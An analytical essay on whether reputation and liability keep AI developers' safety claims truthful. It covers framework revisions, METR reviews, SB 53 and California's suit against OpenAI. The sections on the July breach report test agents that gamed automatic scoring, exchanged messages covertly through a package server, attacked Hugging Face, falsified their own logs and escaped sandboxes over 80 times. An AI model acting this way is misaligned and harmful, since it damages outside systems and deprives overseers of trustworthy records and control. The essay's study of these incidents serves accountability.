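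The usual explanation, given by Polinsky and Shavell, is that strangers harmed by a company cannot stop buying from it because they were not its customers. Customers who have not been harmed themselves have little reason to expect worse treatment in future. Averages across all kinds of misconduct are misleading for the same reason, since the reputational penalty may be severe for deceiving customers and almost nothing for harming neighbours.

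A false safety claim can deceive customers about a danger to other people. A customer who relied on the claim might doubt everything else the company tells him, or he may not care much because the danger is to others. None of these studies isolates this situation, so they don't show which reaction is more likely.

In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties. In the running example, where one lie in ten is discovered, the fine would have to be 10 instead of 7.

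### How DuPont's pollution paid

Internal documents from the chemical company DuPont give an unusual view of how a company weighed these penalties in advance. DuPont used a substance called PFOA, or C8, to make its non-stick coating Teflon, and released it into the air, soil and water around its plant in West Virginia. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, read thousands of these documents, which lawsuits had brought to light.

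By 1984 DuPont's staff knew that the chemical was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year they learned that it had reached the drinking water of nearby communities. Executives met to decide whether to stop using the chemical, pay for equipment to reduce the pollution, or go on as before. They chose to go on as before, and the company then doubled production.

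It is hard to argue that DuPont underestimated the danger, since staff described the chemical in the documents as the company's "number one legal issue". Shapira and Zingales calculated that even if the executives had correctly foreseen a penalty of a billion dollars, polluting without the equipment would have been more profitable as long as they put the chance of being caught and punished below 19%. Nobody knows what chance they had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales think it must have been below 19%, because the company was held to account only through a series of unlikely events.

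Most of this comes from delay. DuPont began to pay significant penalties in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. A billion dollars in 2017 was worth about $100 million in 1984, which implies a discount rate of about 7% a year. If the company had expected to pay the billion dollars immediately, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of punishment was below about 2%.

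The delay protected the executives even more than the company. By the time the story reached the newspapers, those involved in the 1980s had died or retired, or were not mentioned in the coverage. They are a real example of the manager who expects to leave before the truth comes out.

The truth came out late partly because the company held most of the evidence and could influence what others learned:

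- The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies go on using chemicals that were already in use, and relied on them to report any dangers they found. A company with a profitable chemical therefore had good reason not to look for any.
- Outside chemists who tried to study the effects of PFOA met with refusals.
- After damaging facts reached the regulators, DuPont could soften enforcement by hiring former officials.
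- Large chemical companies could also cast doubt on the science, so that people who heard the bad news did not know whether to believe it.

Shapira and Zingales conclude from the DuPont case that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails to deter harm that is delayed, spread over many people and uncertain. This is consistent with the calculation for lies that are discovered late, though DuPont's main offence was staying silent about what it knew.

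They also doubt that heavier penalties would have helped much, because a company that risks a larger penalty has more reason to hide the facts. They prefer measures that bring the facts out sooner. One would let people with inside knowledge sue polluters on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Another would hold directors more strictly to their duty to find out what is happening inside the company. They would also change the rules on interest so that a company could not gain by delaying payment.

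One company's history cannot show how common such decisions are. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender, with a long-standing reputation for looking after its workers and neighbours, which makes the case more worrying. It is also another case that someone detected. Lawyers obtained DuPont's files because the company eventually failed to keep the matter hidden, and researchers would have no such files from a company that succeeded.

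### Raising and lowering liability

Researchers can also study changes in the law by comparing what companies and advisers told the public before and after. After many highly rated mortgage securities turned out to be nearly worthless in the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which made it easier for investors to sue the agencies that rate bonds.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that rating agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings after the Act, but found no evidence that the ratings became more accurate. The agencies more often gave poor ratings to companies that did not later default, and investors learned less from a downgrade than before.

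A penalty for only one kind of mistake can easily make low ratings less informative. Suppose an agency earns 1 more from a high rating than from a low one, and expects a penalty of 100 if a bond it rated highly defaults. It then gives a high rating only to bonds with less than a 1% chance of default. If the penalty rises to 200, the limit falls to 0.5%, and a bond with a 0.7% chance of default now gets a low rating, although its risk hasn't changed. The agency has no more information than before, and its low rating covers a wider range of bonds.

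Dimitrov and colleagues explain the result with Morris's model, in which an honest adviser shades her advice to avoid looking biased. Similarly, a rating agency can rate companies harshly to show that it doesn't favour the ones that pay it. In support of this, they found stronger effects in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, had a small market share, and where Moody's and Standard & Poor's therefore had more reputation to protect. On this reading, liability made ratings less informative because it made the agencies worry more about their reputations.

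The study's obvious weakness is that the Act applied to every agency at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Dimitrov and colleagues tried to rule out the effects of the economic cycle, but the agencies were also under heavy public criticism after the crisis and might have become more cautious without any new law. Corporate bonds were also not where the worst failures had occurred. Ratings of mortgage securities had more room to improve, and the study does not show whether they did.

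Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states made a change in the opposite direction, adopting laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue a company's directors on the company's behalf. Shareholders first had to ask the board to act, and boards seldom agree to sue their own members. The states adopted these laws at different times, which makes a better comparison possible. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, compared companies covered by the laws with companies not yet covered. The covered companies published more earnings forecasts and more voluntary announcements, and wrote longer discussions of their results in their annual reports. The effect came mainly from companies that had faced a higher risk of such suits.

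Bourveau and colleagues' result suggests that fear of being sued keeps some companies quiet. This seems at odds with the SEC's observation in 1997 that companies had not made use of the new safe harbour for forecasts, though the SEC was looking at only the first year of the new rules. The state laws also left federal suits for securities fraud in place, so a company that lied to its investors could still be sued. The result therefore shows the effect of removing one threat while a more relevant one remained. A longer report is also not necessarily more truthful, as the boilerplate in companies' lists of risks shows.

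## Has reputation kept AI developers' safety claims truthful?

The share-price studies drew on hundreds of companies whose misconduct had come to light, but only about a dozen companies publish policies for managing catastrophic risks from their AI models. The evidence about these developers therefore comes from individual cases, one careful count of how they revise their promises, and some theory.

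### Who can punish a developer, and what they can see

Customers can check very little of what a developer says about rare dangers. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, compared typical claims with the material a reader would need to check them. To check a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests, a reader needs the requests and the instructions for scoring the answers, and developers usually withhold both. When a developer says that outside experts got no dangerous help with weapons from its model, it almost never publishes how the experts tested the model or how much help would have counted as dangerous.

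Even a customer who catches a developer exaggerating its model's safety may keep buying, because a model that writes good code is just as useful to him whether or not it could help a stranger make a weapon. He is like the receiver who would accept every release without a report, and a developer loses nothing when such a receiver stops believing it.

Investors can sell their shares or demand better terms, and a company that offers shares to the public must disclose a good deal to them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its progress. But faster research also promises better products sooner, so shareholders may welcome a disclosure that alarms safety researchers. Investors have reason to punish a company for understating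 a danger mainly if they expect lawsuits, new rules or lost customers to follow.

Employees see test results and internal messages that few outsiders can see, and developers need skilled staff and care when they leave. But an employee who exposes her employer may lose her job and reduce the value of any shares she holds.

Partners include the businesses that build products on a model and the evaluators that test it, and some of them see confidential material. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. A partner that publicly accuses a developer may lose the access it relied on to make the accusation.

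Governments can stop buying from a developer or stop listening to its advice on new laws. They also receive reports that the public does not. California, for example, requires developers to send it quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what developers must disclose about such models. They add that a developer may have a reputational reason to say little, because admitting that its models work with little human oversight could attract regulators' attention.

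The people a false claim endangers may not belong to any of these groups. If a developer wrongly says that its model cannot help someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients are not customers who can stop buying from it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market pressure gives companies too little reason to prevent catastrophic accidents of this kind. That fits the evidence that companies lose little reputation when they harm people they don't do business with.

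### Promises that change without notice

Outsiders can most easily hold a developer to its safety framework, a document that says which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if a model has one. But a developer can rewrite a promise it would otherwise break, and people can't object to a change they don't notice.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of this rewriting developers disclose. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions, then traced every commitment from the old text to the new one in twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change was material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, what would trigger it or how binding it was. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment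 had changed, and in which direction.

| Developer | Revisions compared | Material changes | Explained | Partly explained | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 165 | 63 | 63 | 39 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
| Meta | 1 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver | 1 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| These six together | 8 | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |
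| xAI | 4 | 88 | 0 (published no explanation) | 0 | 88 |

The six developers that published explanations did not fully explain 64% of their material changes and did not mention 30% at all. Across all seven developers, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. The six did not fully explain 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

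Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020 to 2024 rate. The new version dropped the figure and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. It made this optional and did not include the change in its list of twelve changes.

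The table is somewhat unfair to Anthropic because it leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu traced one of these in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written explanations left out two. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, which accounts for 86 of its 165 changes.

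These counts depend on considerable judgement. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classification, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person checked them independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample of fifty commitments, they agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a developer had explained a change fully or only partly. Their classifications gave rates of unexplained change three to six points lower than Zhu's.

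Zhu does not infer that developers hide changes on purpose, since the people who write the explanations may describe only the parts they worked on. The new texts are also public, so anyone willing to compare two long documents can find what changed. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction. California has required a justification for material changes since January 2026. The share of these changes without a full explanation was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show much about the rule's effect.

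### How the truth came out in four cases

In 2026 people learned that four claims or assumptions about AI safety had been wrong or incomplete.

| Earlier claim or assumption | Who brought out the facts | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published scores on one test reflected a change in grading | Anthropic | About two weeks |
| OpenAI's test agents could not communicate with one another | OpenAI and METR | 46 days from the attack to METR's report |
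| AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research | METR, using documents from Anthropic | 83 days |
| Anthropic's filters against misuse had no serious gap | Anthropic | Up to eleven months |

The investigators did not study whether any of these cases led to a loss of business, staff or influence. A fall in sales or a resignation soon afterwards could have had many other causes.

The second case began in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they could exploit flaws in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared server for software packages. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring. On 11 July they began an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for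 sharing AI models, in which about 700 of them took part. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked.

OpenAI had been wrong about the agents' isolation, but that does not mean it lied. California sued the company over the breach in November, but the lawsuit does not show how much trust the company lost.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they succeeded on a small scale, making parts of the log show a different command from the one they ran. Auditors use such logs to check claims about conduct, so a developer could report exactly what its logs show and still unknowingly mislead the public.

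In the third case, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The company's policy counts a doubling of the pace of progress as dramatic acceleration if AI is the plausible cause. METR read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company's central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

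METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Nobody could prove Anthropic's public wording false, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR also estimated the acceleration at Anthropic in October, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). With that much uncertainty, "less than 2" is as hard to disprove as a claim of two stars in the Lyon experiment. Readers did not know about Anthropic's own doubt. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. The timing alone does not show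 that METR prompted the change.

The fourth case is the best evidence here that reputation can make a developer more truthful. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for misuse. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the company also raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to reveal, and that he thought somewhat better of it for doing so. A developer that expects this response has a reason to admit mistakes. Mowshowitz added that his view assumed Anthropic was not leaving out the worst, which readers had no way to check.

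### Evaluators who need an invitation

Outside evaluators can see much more than other outsiders. To investigate the breach, METR sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts. Charnock and colleagues report that another METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation but accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000.

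But developers decide whether to give evaluators access and what they may examine. OpenAI excluded its agents' earlier incidents in training and their later intrusion into its own systems from METR's investigation, and it had the right to remove any information that was not public. At Anthropic, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore had to trust METR's conclusions about Anthropic, much as they had previously had to trust the company's own claims.

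Evaluators also have to consider whether companies will invite them back. METR wrote that it knew its report on the breach might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator in this position may lose the access that makes its reports useful if it looks too hostile to companies, whereas the honest expert in Morris's model fears looking friendly to industry.

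Evaluators may also take months to correct the public record. When METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, it still expected the company to update the public version.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders should also investigate why agents misbehave and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

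Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, let researchers show sensitive evidence to confidential reviewers. Researchers who could not share the evidence even in confidence could no longer use it to argue in a paper that a model is safe enough to release. A developer could keep its secrets, but it would lose the scientific prestige that publication gives a safety claim.

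### Few firms and a shared reputation

Reputation should work better in an industry with few firms, because journalists and customers can remember what each one said. But customers also have few alternatives, and if they leave one developer for another that is just as secretive, they still can't check the claims they rely on. In 2025, AI developers in a transparency index scored 40 out of 100 on average, so a secretive one does not stand out much.

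A scandal at one developer might also make the public distrust all of them. Trout calls a disaster with this effect an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at a US nuclear plant. If developers share a reputation, each gains from the others' care and suffers only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

Suppose an accident at any one of five developers would cost each of them 1 unit of future business, and one developer could prevent its own accident by spending 2 units. The five developers together would save 5 units, but that developer would save only 1, so it would not spend the money.

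A shared reputation also weakens the incentive to tell the truth. Suppose the developer in the running example has four rivals, each with a 5% chance per release of causing a scandal that ends trust in everyone. The chance that at least one of them causes such a scandal is about 19%. With a δ of 0.9, this is above the one-in-six threshold at which the developer starts to lie, even if every lie is discovered immediately.

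Developers therefore have a reason to watch one another. But a developer that exposed a rival's lie might set off the distrust it feared, so it may prefer to say nothing in public. This assumes that customers blame the whole industry. If they moved from a disgraced developer to its rivals instead, the rivals would gain from exposing it.

Trout suggests that the government make developers pay for their own risks by requiring them to insure against catastrophes, ideally with a single specialised insurer that they would own together. An insurer can inspect its clients, refuse to cover those that ignore its conditions, and charge careless ones more. Trout does not expect developers to set up such an insurer without a legal requirement. Critics of the general idea point to insurers that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout works for the Artificial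 Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

### Frequent releases and public departures

Anthropic published system cards for new models in June, September and November 2026. A developer that releases this often has good reason to be careful with claims that others can check quickly, such as the test scores that Anthropic corrected in June. But frequent releases give it little reason to be careful with claims that take years to check, as most claims about rare dangers do.

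A developer that expects drastic change before then also has less reason to care about its reputation. Cotra calculates, by simple extrapolation, that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic kept compounding, it would lead to superintelligence within a year.

An employee who resigns in protest is more believable than a company that praises its own product, because she gives something up by resigning. Her resignation is good evidence that she thinks the danger is serious, but weaker evidence that any particular statement by her employer was false, since colleagues who know the same facts may have stayed. Unless she can show documents, outsiders have to choose between her judgement and the company's.

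### Will the press and the users check?

Journalists spread METR's findings quickly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appeared the day METR published them. But the journalists depended on METR, which depended on access Anthropic had granted.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models when journalists and other commentators would investigate AI developers for themselves. In the model, large populations of commentators, users, developers and regulators tend to copy whichever behaviour is most rewarding. A commentator can pay to find out whether a developer's product is safe, or save the money and guess. If commentators investigate reliably, developers make safe products even when regulators do nothing.

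Whether commentators investigate depends on how much investigating lowers their payoff and how much being right raises it. In one version of the game, a guess is wrong half the time and a wrong recommendation lowers the commentator's payoff by 1. If all users follow the recommendations and investigating lowers the payoff by 0.5, any reward for being right makes investigating worthwhile. If investigating lowers it by 5, the reward has to be more than 9. Balabanova and colleagues also had two older language models play the four roles, and the commentators again investigated when the reward was high enough.

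The model assumes that an investigation always reveals the truth and that the public learns which commentators were right. Both assumptions are doubtful for claims about rare dangers. A newspaper that wrongly reassures its readers about a catastrophic risk may never be proved wrong, so it gains little by investigating.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, ask when users will check a developer's product themselves. In their model, a user deals with one developer for ten rounds. She can use the product without checking it, refuse to use it, or check it in every round and stop using it once she finds it unsafe. She can also check it every round until the developer has earned or lost her trust, and only occasionally after that.

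In the main simulations, the user gains 4 per round from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 in each round that she uses its product, spends 0.5 to make the product safe, and incurs a penalty for releasing an unsafe one.

In the three simple stable outcomes, users avoid unsafe products, adopt unsafe products that are still worth having, or adopt safe ones. Universal adoption of safe products is stable only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety, because users eventually stop checking.

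A penalty of only 0.1 is too small to make safety the more profitable choice unless developers also risk losing users. A safe product earns them 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but an average of only 0.39 from one who does, because she leaves after the first round. Safety is therefore more profitable if at least about 11% of users check. But once most developers are safe, each user saves money by leaving the checking to others, and if too many do, developers can profit by cutting safety again.

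The outcome then depends on the cost of checking. When it is low, developers in the simulations quickly become safe. When it is 0.5 per round, they alternate between safe and unsafe periods. When it is 1, checking costs more than the harm it prevents, so developers become unsafe and users stop using the products. When the simulated users and developers learn by trial and error, developers stay safe at somewhat higher checking costs because some users keep checking.

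Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make checking cheap, for example through audits and published test results, and should penalize unsafe development by more than it saves developers. They acknowledge that the model leaves out incidents that people can only partly see. In the model, a user who checks always learns whether the product was safe, but a real customer could pay for an expensive test and still miss a rare danger.

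The model also assumes that the user suffers the harm herself. If an unsafe product mainly endangers other people, she has even less reason to pay for a check.

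## What does legal liability add for AI safety claims?

The law can make a developer pay for a false claim even if the customers it misled keep buying from it. Until recently, only general rules against deception applied to AI safety claims. Since January 2026, California has also had a law on what AI developers say about catastrophic risk.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law firm ZwillGen explains that large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people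 about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

SB 53's ban does not cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exception among the amendments that softened the bill. The exception protects a developer whose careful estimate turns out to be wrong. But a developer that sincerely says a risk is very low without having run any relevant tests could be liable, because its belief had no reasonable basis. An investor suing the same developer for fraud would have to prove that it knew the statement was false or was reckless.

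The ban also covers a narrow range of subjects. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers would probably fall outside this definition.

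In California, a large developer that makes a false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* gives the same maximum for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking the developer's own framework. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller one that makes a false statement breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

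Penalizing a developer for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. Most of the changes Zhu traced weakened commitments, but some of those changes came before the law, and developers had other reasons to make them, so the law may have had little effect.

New York's RAISE Act contains a very similar ban, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has adopted a similar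 framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it asks, and refusing it access to a model. The rule on information applies to what a provider tells the Commission, so a false launch post would bring a fine only if it broke some other duty.

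### How the fines compare with the gain from a lie

A fine deters a lie only if *pF*, the chance of the fine times its size, is at least as large as the gain from lying. Suppose a false safety claim lets a developer release a model one week earlier and keep a tenth of that week's revenue as extra profit. The gain is about $1 million for a developer with revenue of $500 million a year, and about $96 million for one with $50 billion, roughly the scale of the largest AI companies. The table assumes a 10% chance of a fine.

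| Maximum fine | Expected fine, revenue of $500 million | Expected fine, revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation ($1 million) | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| New York, later violation ($3 million) | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| SB 53 before amendment ($10 million) | $1 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act (3% of turnover or €15 million) | $1.5 million or more | $150 million |
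| *Gain from the lie* | *$1 million* | *$96 million* |

The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter lying in both cases because it grows with the company. SB 53's maximum is too small by a factor of ten for the smaller developer and by nearly a thousand for the larger one. Better detection could not close the larger developer's gap, because a $1 million fine would be about 1% of the gain even if it were certain to be imposed. However, a single false sentence may not speed up a release, and SB 53's fine may well be enough to deter lies that earn very little.

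The low maximum also limits the harm done by mistaken penalties. A comment on the online summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* warns that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. If the state wrongly imposed the maximum fine on one truthful statement in a hundred, the average cost per truthful statement would be $10,000. That gives a large company little reason to keep quiet, though legal fees and bad publicity could.

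### General consumer law

State consumer-protection laws set lower fines per violation than SB 53, but the number of violations can be very large. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. Hyundai* describes these penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition. Courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

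If the chance of a fine is 10%, the fine would have to be about $960 million to deter the larger developer in the example. At $2,500 per violation, that would take about 385,000 violations, which is conceivable for a claim sent to millions of users but much less likely for a sentence in a system card that a few thousand people read.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under its consumer-protection law on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company encouraged self-harm and violence through ChatGPT while falsely assuring users that the product was safe. The state also alleges fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Suing Altman personally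 matters for deterrence because a manager who expects to leave before the truth comes out does not care much about what his company will later pay.

Claims about a chatbot's effect on its users are easier to test than claims about catastrophe, because millions of people use the product and those it hurts, or their families, can complain. Consumer law was also written for statements that customers rely on, and customers may find it hard to show that an assurance about the risk to strangers influenced their decision to buy.

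### When a developer sells shares

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public exposes it to liability that privately owned developers mostly avoid. Once a registration statement takes effect, investors can sue under Section 11 without proving that the company knew its statements were false. The safe harbour for forecasts does not apply to an initial public offering. Investors also need not wait for the Attorney General to act, which probably raises *p*.

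Damages depend on how far the share price falls and are capped at the price at which the company sold the shares. Suppose a developer raises $20 billion, and the price drops by 10% when people learn that the statement was false. Investors could then recover up to $2 billion. If the developer has a 10% chance of losing in court, its expected cost is up to $200 million, compared with $0.1 million under SB 53 for the same statement.

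Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, then reported in an amendment that it had met it. The change shows how legal liability can affect safety disclosures. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened, so the earlier wording could have become misleading if Anthropic had left it in place after changing its assessment. Section 11 judges a registration statement as of the date it takes effect, so a company can correct a draft before then without becoming liable for the old version. The amendment fits the incentive to make such corrections in time, though METR's findings may also have prompted it.

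After a company lists its shares, investors can also sue it for securities fraud if its launch posts or system cards mislead them. But they must show a loss, and they have none if a hidden danger to the public does not affect the share price. Shareholders who welcome faster AI research would likewise have no loss to sue over if the company had understated the speedup.

### California's case against OpenAI

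On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July breach, in which its test agents attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading its customers and the public. These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. According to Bonta, OpenAI gave misleading assurances that:

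- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in secure environments, or sandboxes, strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage;
- it kept experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight.

Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. He also relies on OpenAI's account that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Arntz (2026), *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*, published by the security firm Malwarebytes, reports the state's more specific allegation that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not monitor its models' reasoning live in the training and testing environments involved.

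All three assurances are claims about OpenAI's conduct. The company's logs and staff messages should show what it monitored and when, so a court can test the assurances without estimating the chance of a disaster. The opening of the complaint does not quote any published risk estimate as a lie, though a state lawyer looking for misleading statements could have found plenty of vague estimates. That fits the Lyon experiment, where a single card could expose only the bolder lies.

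In its lawsuit against two OpenAI entities, California seeks a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, an end to the alleged public nuisance, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each entity, and the profits from the alleged conduct (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). Giving up profits is not enough to deter a lie unless discovery is certain. A company with a 10% chance of having to return its gain still expects to keep 90% of it on average.

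OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He listed the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published since the breach and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it took misalignment seriously and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's Office (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

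### Why the case uses older laws

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, which the state said fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. While amending the bill, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm. The agents broke into another company's servers and took up two weeks of its security team's time, but nobody was hurt.

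SB 53's ban on false statements and its penalty for developers that don't follow their own frameworks might still apply. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. But the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, and OpenAI could argue that it reasonably believed its sandbox would work. It could also argue that its assurances were about computer security, not an incident with more than 50 victims.

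The Unfair Competition Law avoids most of these difficulties. The state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that any particular person lost money. The law has no fixed exception for sincere mistakes.

The nuisance claim does not depend on a false statement. Under California law, interfering with a community's use of its property can be a public nuisance, and Arntz explains that the property in this case includes computer systems. Hugging Face and the other alleged victims had no part in OpenAI's testing, and harming outsiders like them does little damage to a company's reputation. The claim also gives developers less reason to stay silent, because a developer that never described its safeguards could avoid a suit for deception but still be liable for testing dangerous models carelessly.

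Fifteen other states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In their letter, quoted by City & State PA (2026), they too relied on general laws, suggesting that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

### What the suit brought out, and what it may keep in

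When California sued, four months after the attack, OpenAI and METR had already published how many agents took part and how they communicated. The most important new fact was that, according to Bonta, OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that its agents had escaped its control "over 80 times" in tests. Customers, investors and outside evaluators had not uncovered this, and METR's investigation covered only one breach.

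The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. Eighty agents that each opened a forbidden web page would be much less worrying than eighty attacks on other companies. Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. His office served a subpoena on 30 September, and he says OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

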